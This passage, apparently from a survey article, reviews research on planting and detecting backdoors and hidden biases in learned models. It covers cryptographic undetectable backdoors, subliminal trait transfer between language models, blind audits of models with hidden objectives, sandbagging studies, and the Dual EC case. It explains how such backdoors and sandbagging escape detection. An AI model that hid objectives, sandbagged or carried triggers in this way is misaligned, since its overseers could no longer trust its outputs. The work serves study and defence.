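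The trigger has to be random because otherwise the defender might do no better than guess, even against very simple models. Suppose every model in some family approves exactly one application and refuses all others. If the attacker could choose both models after seeing the trigger, f could approve only the trigger, and f* could approve only some other random application. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then receive a model that approves one random application, together with a different random application that the model refuses, and so could not tell which model it had.

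In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f first, so f almost certainly refuses the trigger. The backdoored model must then approve it, and the defender can flag any application that the model approves. This rule limits how far the theorems apply to Snoogle, which designs its doctored applications rather than drawing them at random.

### How flexible the model is

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which a family of models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, models that approve loans only up to some limit have a VC dimension of 1. Any single amount can be approved or refused by changing the limit, but no limit approves £20,000 while refusing £10,000.

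For a family with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ stands for a constant factor. The defender can achieve this by using the model's answers to other inputs to predict its answer to the suspect one:

1. Run the model on about 1/(5ε) random inputs.
2. Use a standard learning method to predict, from those answers alone, the answer to the suspect input.
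3. Repeat with fresh inputs many times, and take a majority vote.
4. Flag the input if the vote disagrees with the model's own answer.

Each batch has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an input on which f and f* disagree, so most batches contain only honest answers. If d = 100 and ε is one in a million, a batch has about 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defender errs at most about 0.15 per cent of the time.

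The method fails when the family is so flexible that other answers give no information about the suspect one. Suppose there are only d possible applications and the honest model's answer to each was decided by a coin toss. An attacker who reverses one answer changes a fraction 1/d of the answers without breaking any pattern the defender could check.

A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. For a VC dimension of ten billion, the proof would guarantee 99 per cent success only against backdoors that affect fewer than about 7 in 100 trillion inputs. Signature triggers are far rarer than that, but the theorem's learning method takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model.

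The voting defence wouldn't stop steady steering, however much computing power the defender had. It learns from the suspect model's own answers, so if the model's estimates of repair risk are too low for all of one contractor's bridges, the defence's predictions will be too low as well. It doesn't cover hidden signals either. When Christiano and colleagues extend the game to numerical answers, they count a change as a backdoor only if it shifts the answer to the trigger by at least 1, whereas a signal might shift a probability by less than 0.01.

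### What an efficient defender can do

A defender can use the same voting method efficiently if an efficient algorithm can learn the family of models from random examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. Christiano and colleagues also show that defence can be much faster than learning.

Their example is the decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads to another question or to an endpoint (a "leaf") that gives the result. Suppose f has 1,000 leaves, every combination of answers is equally common, and f and f* disagree on at most 2^−40 of inputs. Let a and b be the number of questions on the trigger's path through f and f*, respectively. Any input that shares the trigger's answers to all those questions reaches the same two leaves, so the models disagree on at least 2^−(a+b) of inputs. Therefore a + b is at least 40.

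In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more questions deep. The attacker had to choose f before seeing the trigger, so a is almost always below 20, which means b is above 20. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes 20 or more questions. This requires only one run of the tree and no other examples.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses how the model reached its answer. They would like similar defences for other models but have few examples. One obstacle is a logical formula that Thomas Read found. It differs from an honest formula on a single input, yet on random inputs each of its AND and OR gates receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a defender could not detect the difference by looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination.

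If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the attacker can also defeat every efficient defender with ordinary programs of polynomial size. The honest model f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a secret key. After seeing the trigger, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which computes the function correctly on every other input but gives no useful information about its value on the trigger. The attacker builds f* from the punctured key, writes in the wrong answer for the trigger, and obfuscates the result.

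Only one input in 2^n now has a wrong answer, where n is the length of the input in bits. The obfuscation hides the use of a punctured key. Without the full key, an efficient defender can't distinguish the right answer to the trigger from a random bit, so it can recognise the wrong answer only negligibly better than by guessing.

Kaneko's theorem about conditions installed through labels doesn't apply here, because this attacker chooses the function directly. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction. However, they think a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already find networks hard to reverse-engineer. They are also wary of relying on defences against deceptive alignment that learn from examples, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model.

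### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose the input, but assumes that the attacker has no control over the true relationship between inputs and outcomes, and that this relationship has a simple form. The defender replaces the model's answer with one that would be practically the same whichever accurate model the attacker had supplied. The defender does this without trying to decide whether the input is a trigger.

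The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. In the simplest case, the right answer is a linear function in clock arithmetic, such as 7x with numbers starting again from zero at 101. Suppose a model is right almost everywhere but has a backdoor at x = 20, where it returns 0 instead of 39. The defender picks a random number r, say 58, asks for the answers at x + r and r, and subtracts:

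f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) = f(78) − f(58) = 41 − 2 = 39

Each query, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so neither reveals that the defender is interested in 20. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, the subtraction gives a wrong answer at most 2 per cent of the time. If the defender repeats it 11 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of error falls below 3 in 100 million.

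This doesn't work directly for quantities such as income, which don't wrap around to zero after reaching a maximum. The sum x + r might fall outside the realistic range, and its distribution depends on x, so an attacker who knows x can put wrong answers where the query is likely to fall. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this by choosing two random points on a straight line through x so that each point, on its own, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The defender queries the model at both points and extends the line through the two answers to x. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional wrong answers.

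The defender doesn't need to know any true outcomes, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, the number of quantities in an input. But the two points tend to be much closer to each other than to x, so extending the line multiplies small errors by roughly n. To guarantee an answer within δ of the truth for every input, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the recorded outcome on at least 99 per cent of inputs, which is 0.0000025 for 1,000 quantities and a δ of 0.05. The method also works for polynomials of degree k, using k + 1 points on the line, but errors can then grow by a factor of about (nk²)^k, or about 700 million for a cubic in 100 quantities.

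### Removing steering as well

The basic linear method keeps the answer within δ of the truth, but the attacker can still steer where in that range it falls. For example, the attacker could make a predictor put every estimate for one contractor's bridges at the bottom of the range.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can remove this bias if they also assume that the noise in the true outcomes is harmless and independent of the input. They show that the attacker can shift the final answer only by making the model's errors grow or shrink steadily with distance from x. The defender can estimate this shift by comparing the model's predictions with some true outcomes, and then subtract it. Each answer is then correct on average, although the attacker can still influence how much the answers vary.

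The attacker could also use the freedom within δ to send a hidden signal. The defender can limit this, as with other hidden signals, by rounding answers to randomly chosen points. If δ is 0.001 and the defender rounds to steps of 0.01, the attacker's choice can change the reported answer at most about one time in ten. However, rounding also raises the maximum error from 0.001 to 0.011.

A stronger theorem covers inputs made up of n yes-or-no answers. Any function of such answers is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether a particular set of answers contains an odd or even number of yeses. The theorem applies when the truth is close to a function in which every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. The defender then takes three steps:

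1. Query the suspect model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which lists the parities with large weights.
2. Discard the model, and estimate each weight on the list from fresh cases with known outcomes.
3. Add the weighted parities together to make a new model.

If the suspect model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², the list will almost certainly be the same whatever model the attacker supplied. The weights come from real outcomes, so the attacker has almost no influence on them either. The new model therefore can't carry over a dormant trigger, a hidden signal or steering from the old one, but it could still reproduce a bias in the fresh cases.

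This is the only one of these theorems that guarantees the removal of all three kinds of bias, but its conditions are strict. It covers, for instance, decision trees that check at most ten of the 1,024 yes-or-no answers in each input. Researchers conjecture that no efficient method can learn such functions from random examples alone, so cleaning a suspect model could take much less computation than training a new one. However, the suspect model would have to be wrong on fewer than 3 in 100 million inputs, and every combination of answers would have to be equally common, which is not true of real loan applications.

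Both this theorem and the basic linear one count unpredictability in the outcomes as error, which is a further problem for predictors of uncertain events. If a bridge has a 30 per cent chance of needing repairs, the recorded outcome will be 0 or 1, so even a perfect estimate will be far from it. These theorems therefore suit questions with nearly certain answers much better than the questions people usually ask forecasters.

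No version of the method can work for every relationship between inputs and outcomes. If knowing the right answer to one question doesn't help predict the right answers to others, querying the model on other questions doesn't help. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that cleaning a model then takes as much data as training a new one, up to a constant factor. They regard their results as preliminary evidence that the approach might eventually work for real models. Their proofs are far from covering large language models, since nobody knows of a simple formula for a language model's right answers and its inputs are far from uniformly distributed.

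### Averaging over nearby inputs

The 2022 paper that introduced undetectable backdoors also includes a defence that requires less structure. Goldwasser and colleagues add random noise to the input many times and average the model's answers. Suppose the answers lie between −1 and 1, and the noise added to each number in the input has standard deviation σ. If changing x to x′ moves the input by a distance ‖x − x′‖, the averaged answer h̃ satisfies

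|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − x′‖

This holds for any model, however maliciously it was designed. For a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 1, a σ of about 38 limits the effect to 0.1. But the averaging is slow. By the standard formula, estimating the average to within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,200 runs of the model.

The noise can also blur real differences between inputs. For uniformly distributed inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging adds at most 2Lσ√n to the average error, where L is the fastest rate at which the right answer changes with the input. With a σ of 38 and 10,000 numbers in the input, this limit is about 7,600L, so it is useful only if the right answer hardly changes even between distant inputs. Experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter on several natural networks suggest that the loss may be smaller in practice. A bank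 can measure the loss on cases with known outcomes.

The defence works only if the bank has some limit on the size of the trigger. If Snoogle knows σ, it can design a trigger that makes larger changes to the application. It can also protect the signature with an error-correcting code, so that the model can recover the signature after noise damages part of it. The bank could add more noise, but enough noise would make the model useless for ordinary applications too.

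Some backdoors don't need a trigger of any particular size. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest company, which has included a secret list of favoured taxpayers. The company can make the model clear a favoured person's return and every return very similar to it. Averaging the model's answers over similar returns then only averages wrong answers. The line method avoids this by querying points spread across the whole range of inputs, but it needs a much simpler relationship between inputs and outcomes.

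Averaging predictions over similar inputs doesn't remove constant steering either. If a predictor understates the repair risk by 0.05 for a bridge and every similar bridge, the average is also 0.05 too low. Adding noise to the input would probably scramble a hidden signal that depends on the input's exact digits, but a model could preserve the signal by giving the same coded answer for all nearby inputs.

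### Controlling the training

The bank could instead try to stop Snoogle from planting anything. In verified training, the bank and Snoogle agree on the program and the data, and Snoogle delivers the model with a mathematical proof that it ran that program correctly. Checking the proof takes the bank far less work than training, and a dishonest trainer is very unlikely to pass. This would prevent Snoogle from adding a signature check or editing the weights afterwards.

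The proof isn't enough if Snoogle chooses the random numbers, because the random-feature backdoors hide their secret there. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to close this gap:

- The bank supplies the random numbers.
- Snoogle proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together through a coin-flipping protocol, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

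The same precaution should stop Bogdanov and colleagues' collision backdoor, because Snoogle could no longer build the first layer around a secret.

Proving that the training was correct takes considerably more work than the training itself, and Snoogle would presumably pass the cost on to its customers. The more serious limitation, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, is that the method suits a supplier who provides only computing power. Many customers also want the supplier's expertise in choosing the data and designing the program, and a proof of correct execution doesn't show that those choices were honest.

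Verified training also doesn't stop whoever runs the finished model from sending hidden signals by choosing among its possible answers. To prevent this, the operator would have to prove that each answer was generated from the verified weights and from random numbers the operator didn't choose. Even then, the predictor could steer if the agreed data were biased. For example, training on contractors' press releases would produce a predictor that underestimates overruns, even if a valid proof showed that nobody had tampered with the training.

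## Experiments with biases planted in real networks

Most of the proofs about hiding and removing biases concern networks much simpler than the ones people use. Experiments on ordinary networks can show how well a planted bias works and which existing tests find it, but not that every efficient test would miss it, because researchers can only try the tests they have.

### Backdoors in ordinary image classifiers

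The earlier white-box backdoors mostly hide in layers of random numbers that training never changes, but most networks have no such layer. Choudhary and colleagues instead start from a finished image classifier, add random noise to some of the weights in its last layers, and hide the backdoor in the noise. They tried this on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a deeper one (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and two other collections, of house numbers and traffic signs. They also checked whether a defender could remove the backdoor by training the last layers for 20 more passes over a small set of clean images. The figures are percentages, averaged over ten attempts:

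| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Trigger success | Trigger success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
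| House numbers | Vision transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy, while the other networks lost six to nine. Retraining barely affected the backdoor in two cases and nearly removed it in two others, so a defender couldn't rely on retraining.

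Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors, which search for possible triggers in the image or in the network's internal numbers. The detectors' average advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21. Each comparison used only ten backdoored and ten clean models, so even a useless detector would often show an advantage of 0.1 or 0.2 by luck. The best detector, UNICORN, did flag five of the ten backdoored vision transformers trained on traffic signs and none of the clean ones.

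### A clean reference made of noisy models

Choudhary and colleagues also offer a proof that no efficient test can do much better than guessing, even with access to all the weights. The proof compares the backdoored network with a copy that has the noise but no backdoor. They state in their definition that this clean reference "need not coincide" with the models that natural training produces. They argue that the choice is harmless because the noise hardly ever changes the network's answers. In their tests, the noisy and original networks gave the same answer for at least 97 per cent of images. A sound detector should therefore classify the noisy network as clean. If it can't distinguish that network from a backdoored one, it must miss backdoors or raise false alarms.

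This argument works against a detector that examines only a network's answers. But a bank could refuse any network with unexplained noise in its weights. Honest suppliers have little reason to add such noise, so false alarms would do the bank little harm. If Snoogle had started from a public network, the bank could reveal the noise by subtracting the published weights. Without those weights, the noise might be hard to see, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

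An even simpler test would use accuracy alone. On house numbers, the noisy ResNet-18 reference scored 94.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the backdoored version scored 85.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.2. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a tester with labelled images who flagged every model scoring below 93.5 per cent would catch about 94 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flag less than 1 per cent of the clean ones. This doesn't refute the theorem, which only guarantees that efficient tests fail as the layers become very wide, but the guarantee evidently doesn't yet hold for this network. The test would be far less useful against the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

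The proof doesn't specify how wide the layers must be. It relies on the planted clique assumption, which sets no rate at which a tester's advantage must shrink, so nobody can calculate a limit on that advantage for a given network. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than that of the signature backdoor, against which a tester's advantage is negligible in the cryptographic sense.

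### Using a direction the network has already learned

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that Choudhary and colleagues' noisy weights are not a natural reference. Their own backdoor uses a direction that training has already produced in the network's internal numbers, so they don't need to add noise. For example, a network that can tell two kinds of blood cell apart must represent the difference as a direction from one kind to the other. The backdoor makes the network respond more strongly along that direction, so that a faint change to the image moves it from one class to the other.

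The experiments covered 16 combinations of network, image collection and pair of classes, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The trigger succeeded 85 to 100 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell by up to nine percentage points, but by three or less in 11 of the 16 cases.

The same triggers also worked on the untouched networks, though less often. For one pair of blood cell types, the backdoor raised the success rate from 19 to 96 per cent. But for the trigger that made a vision transformer mistake cars for trucks, it raised the rate only from 91 to 95 per cent. Snoogle would gain little by tampering with the network in that case, as with the lattice backdoor that outsiders could outdo.

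The detector Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. Eggen and colleagues also tried removing weights, limiting their size and adding noise to them, allowing accuracy to fall by at most 5 per cent. They conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the network unusable. Some of their results were better for defenders, though. In one test on tissue images, limiting the size of the weights cut the trigger's success rate from 88 to 35 per cent, not far above its 27 per cent on the clean network.

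Eggen and colleagues say they have no proof of full white-box undetectability and offer a conjecture instead, although the title of their paper describes extending "cryptographic undetectability" to modern networks. The existing proof doesn't apply because it requires a random secret direction, and a tester could estimate theirs from the boundary between the two classes. Their conjecture also assumes that the tester can't train clean networks for comparison, which may be true of a small customer of an outside firm but not of a well-funded auditor.

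In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits for language models that stop any efficient tester from triggering the hidden behaviour, even with access to the weights. However, Eggen and colleagues point out that the circuits don't achieve full white-box undetectability.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning, the passing of traits through seemingly unrelated data, in 2025. A typical experiment has five steps:

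1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. Train a student, which is a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often gives the teacher's favourite as its answer, although it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues also found that misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, could pass to a student in this way, and that traits could pass through computer code and written reasoning too.

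van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and then tried actors and politicians. They trained each student on 10,000 answers, and trained a control student on answers from a teacher with no special preference. In the most striking example, the control version of Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, and the student of a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78 per cent.

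The effect was much less reliable elsewhere. It was weaker when the teacher continued chess openings instead of number lists, and it almost vanished in the Ministral model. Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

Ordinary sentences can carry a preference too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, a 2026 study of paraphrased training data, reports that training on faithful paraphrases raised a model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The study used strict checks to make sure the paraphrases added nothing to the original meaning.

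Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. If the student and the teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of training on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The theorem doesn't cover students with different starting weights, and experiments across different kinds of model have given mixed results. The shared starting weights therefore serve partly as a secret key, but anyone can download them if the model is open.

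### Tests that missed the trait and tests that found it

Filters that look for references to the trait don't stop it from passing to the student. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, filtered their data with fixed rules and with another language model, GPT-4.1, as a judge. Preferences still passed to students in all eight of their new experiments, though not for every animal. Summaries of news stories transmitted a preference for whales almost every time, but never a preference for giraffes.

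van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a biased teacher's number lists from a neutral teacher's. Given one list of each kind, it would rank them correctly 53 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. But a student trains on thousands of lists, and a small advantage can add up. If the 53 per cent is not a fluke, the lists are independent and the classifier's scores follow bell curves, adding up the scores of 1,000 lists would identify the kind of teacher about 95 per cent of the time.

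A tester with the same original model can also use subliminal learning as a test, by training a copy on the suspect data and questioning it. The change in its answers may be obvious. When van der Weijden and colleagues asked Qwen for its favourite animal, about 99 per cent of the control student's answers were valid, compared with about 50 per cent for a student trained on a biased teacher's lists. Most of the second student's invalid answers broke the expected format or revealed the preference in some other way.

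This works best for a tester who knows what to ask. Egan and colleagues developed a way to find an unknown trait from the changes that training makes to the weights. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher. Each dataset teaches a different task, but if the teacher has a hidden trait, all of them should push the weights in a similar direction. For any direction v, let c be the distance that a dataset moves the weights along v. The inconsistency of that direction is

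ρ(v) = Var(c) / (mean of c)²

where the variance and mean are taken over the datasets. The method averages the changes and then shrinks the average in directions where the datasets disagree. Suppose the trait's inconsistency is at most 0.1 and that of every useful skill is at least 1. If the changes also meet some further conditions, such as the trait being unrelated to the skills, the theorem says that only about (0.1/1)², or 1 per cent, of the squared length of the result points away from the trait.

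Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences in Qwen, computing the direction from nine tasks and applying it to a tenth. In the tasks they evaluated, they could remove the preference while keeping the student's performance. When they greatly exaggerated the change, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a tester could discover the trait without suspecting it beforehand.

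The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to check what that direction does. It also works only if the trait affects every dataset in much the same way. Egan and colleagues leave traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors, to future work. Even so, their results show that subliminal traits can be detectable when filters miss them.

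The channel is also fragile. Many of these experiments train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter instead of changing all the weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights of the open models they studied. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. With Qwen's standard instructions in both training and testing, the student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9 to as much as 50.4 per cent, but the same student named wolves only about 13 per cent of the time when tested without them. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the LoRA explanation applies there.

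*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests ways to block the transfer. It reports that paraphrasing written reasoning and freezing some of the student's layers were both unreliable, but that a modified training method called liminal fine-tuning reduced the transfer on average.

### Blind audits of hidden behaviour

Researchers running subliminal learning experiments usually know the trait in advance, but investigators in a blind audit have to discover it. In a 2025 audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a language model trained to pursue a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, studied patterns inside the network and tried unusual prompts. One method was to have the model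 write the user's side of the conversation, because it had learned to conceal the objective only when answering as the assistant.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *AuditBench* to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to each model and then make ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

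With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. It easily found behaviours that showed up in everyday answers, such as flattery. It identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. The most useful extra tool used another AI model to write many varied openings for the model being tested to continue, which raised the overall success rate to 58.0 per cent. Tools for reading the network's internal numbers helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

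The agent's success depended heavily on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues instilled the behaviour with documents that described it, the agent with the best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Models trained on example conversations were harder to audit, and the tool's benefit largely disappeared for those given the stronger training against confession. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so these success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

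*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that were not sandbagging, and the investigators did much worse. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five language models, two of which sandbagged on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The team gave the other three odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

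A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 example answers. This helped them find the missed sandbagger, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, no better than accusing every model.

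Further training was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored each sandbagging model's full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models whose sandbagging wasn't deliberately trained in.

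### Why the results are hard to compare

Investigators have often found biases that models acquired through ordinary training, while backdoors based on cryptographic ideas have resisted most of the tests tried on them. This may be partly because the teams in Marks and colleagues' study could follow up any clue, whereas Choudhary and colleagues and Eggen and colleagues mostly ran existing automated tools. A closer investigation might have exposed the backdoor in the ResNet-18 that lost nine points of accuracy.

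Flattery also leaves more evidence than a dormant backdoor. A flattering model flatters many users, so an investigator who talks to it for long enough will probably notice, whereas a backdoor does not affect the model's behavior until somebody supplies the trigger.

The sandbagging models are an exception to this pattern, because they performed badly on ordinary test questions and still escaped detection. The investigators knew the right answers but not how well each model could have done. The most successful of these models imitated the answers of a weaker model, so their mistakes seemed to come from a lack of ability.

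A predictor could steer similarly by withholding information, for example by giving all of a contractor's designs the same average repair risk. An auditor would then have to identify the riskier designs by other means.

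## The Dual EC random number generator and the record of deployed systems

The best-documented suspected backdoor with a secret key in widely used software is in a random number generator, not a learned model. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, supplied the generator, called Dual_EC_DRBG or Dual EC, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in a 2006 standard.

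Encryption software needs random numbers that nobody can guess. A computer usually collects a little real randomness and stretches it with a pseudorandom generator. The generator keeps a secret state, which it uses to compute each output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can compute all the later outputs, including the keys that protect people's messages.

### Two constants and a secret relation

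Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them, so software can multiply a point by a whole number. Computing sP from s and P is easy, but nobody has published a feasible way to recover s from P and sP on the curves that Dual EC uses. The standard specifies two public points, P and Q. In its smallest version, a generator in state s does two things:

1. It computes sQ, takes the point's 256-bit x-coordinate, drops the top 16 bits and outputs the other 240.
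2. It computes sP and uses that point's x-coordinate as the next state.

There is always some number d for which P = dQ. Suppose an eavesdropper knows d and sees one output. The eavesdropper tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, about half of which give a point on the curve. One of these is sQ, and multiplying it by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, Shumow and Ferguson chose their own Q and tested whether they could recover the state from the generator's output. In their tests, 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the correct state.

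Finding d for points that someone else chose would mean solving the hard problem that elliptic-curve cryptography depends on. But a designer who picks a random number e and publishes Q = eP can calculate d from e. An honest designer can instead derive Q from a public string in a way that leaves d unknown to everyone.

Both methods in effect give a random point on the curve, so even a tester with unlimited computing power, who could calculate d, could not tell from Q whether the designer already knew d. The same is almost true of Bogdanov and colleagues' collision backdoor.

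### The bias that analysts could see

Dual EC also had a flaw that anyone could measure. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006), in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*, took blocks of 240 bits and counted how many points on the curve could have produced each one. The average was about 65,537 for Dual EC's blocks, compared with about 65,536 for truly random blocks, because Dual EC produces a block more often when more points can produce it.

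The count varies by about 256 from block to block, so a single block is weak evidence. A test that flags any block with a count above 65,536 has an advantage of about 0.0016. Averaging over 4,000 blocks raises the advantage to about 0.10. By the same reasoning, a tester with around 700,000 blocks, or 21 megabytes of output, could tell Dual EC from true randomness 95 per cent of the time.

This bias arises because the generator drops too few bits. It would be just as large with an honestly chosen Q, because multiplying either kind of Q by a random number gives a random point. A tester could therefore prove that the numbers came from Dual EC without learning whether anybody held the key to the backdoor.

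Experts disagreed about how much the bias mattered. Brown and Gjøsteen (2007), in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator*, argued that it was harmless when software used the numbers as keys or nonces (numbers used only once). In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015), John Kelsey, one of the standard's two listed authors, called the bias a theoretical weakness but acknowledged that it broke NIST's own requirements.

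Dropping many more bits would have fixed the bias. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) point out in *Dual EC* that it would also have closed the backdoor, because the eavesdropper would have had too many possibilities to try. NIST left the output length unchanged.

### From the standard to its withdrawal

In October 2004, before publication, Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, to ask where the constant Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". That private key is the information an eavesdropper would need. Johnson also said that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q openly and that he was not allowed to discuss it in public.

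Two researchers at Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, described the backdoor in a patent application in January 2005. The application became public in July 2006, a month after the standard came out, but few people noticed it until 2013. Members of the standards committee also knew of the problem. According to Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, the obvious remedy was to replace both points with verifiably random ones, but at least one company had already built products with the originals. NIST instead added instructions for users who wanted to generate their own points. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody did. Bernstein and colleagues found a likely reason: products could get government certification only if they used the NSA's points.

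Shumow and Ferguson of Microsoft gave the first widely noticed warning in a short conference talk in August 2007. They said nobody had explained how Q was chosen, so they could not know whether the designer had the key, but they did not accuse NIST of planting a backdoor. That November, NIST responded to a critical article by saying it had no evidence that anyone had the "secret numbers", and it kept Dual EC in the standard.

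In September 2013, newspapers published reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The New York Times wrote that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual EC, and it was the default in BSAFE, a library sold by RSA Security. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, a post on a cryptography blog, describes RSA's response as an unclear sort of denial.

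Within days, NIST (2013) advised everyone to stop using Dual EC and acknowledged that the standard had never described where the default points came from. NIST (2014) removed the generator from its draft guidance the following April. The final revision came out in June 2015, nine years after the original. NIST accepts that new points might have solved the problem, but concluded that the public no longer trusted the algorithm. An outside review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), recommended that NIST hire more experts so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

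### The constant that changed in Juniper's routers

Juniper Networks sold routers that encrypt traffic between offices. In October 2008 it added Dual EC, with its own choice of Q, to ScreenOS, the routers' operating system. Juniper later assured customers that this was safe because a second generator processed Dual EC's output before anything left the router.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. Two routines shared a loop counter. The first left it at 32, past the second's limit of 31, so the second's loop never ran. The same release also increased the length of the random numbers that the routers sent unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs at least about 26 bytes to recover the state, so 20 would have been too few. An accredited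 laboratory had certified the software without noticing that the second generator was idle.

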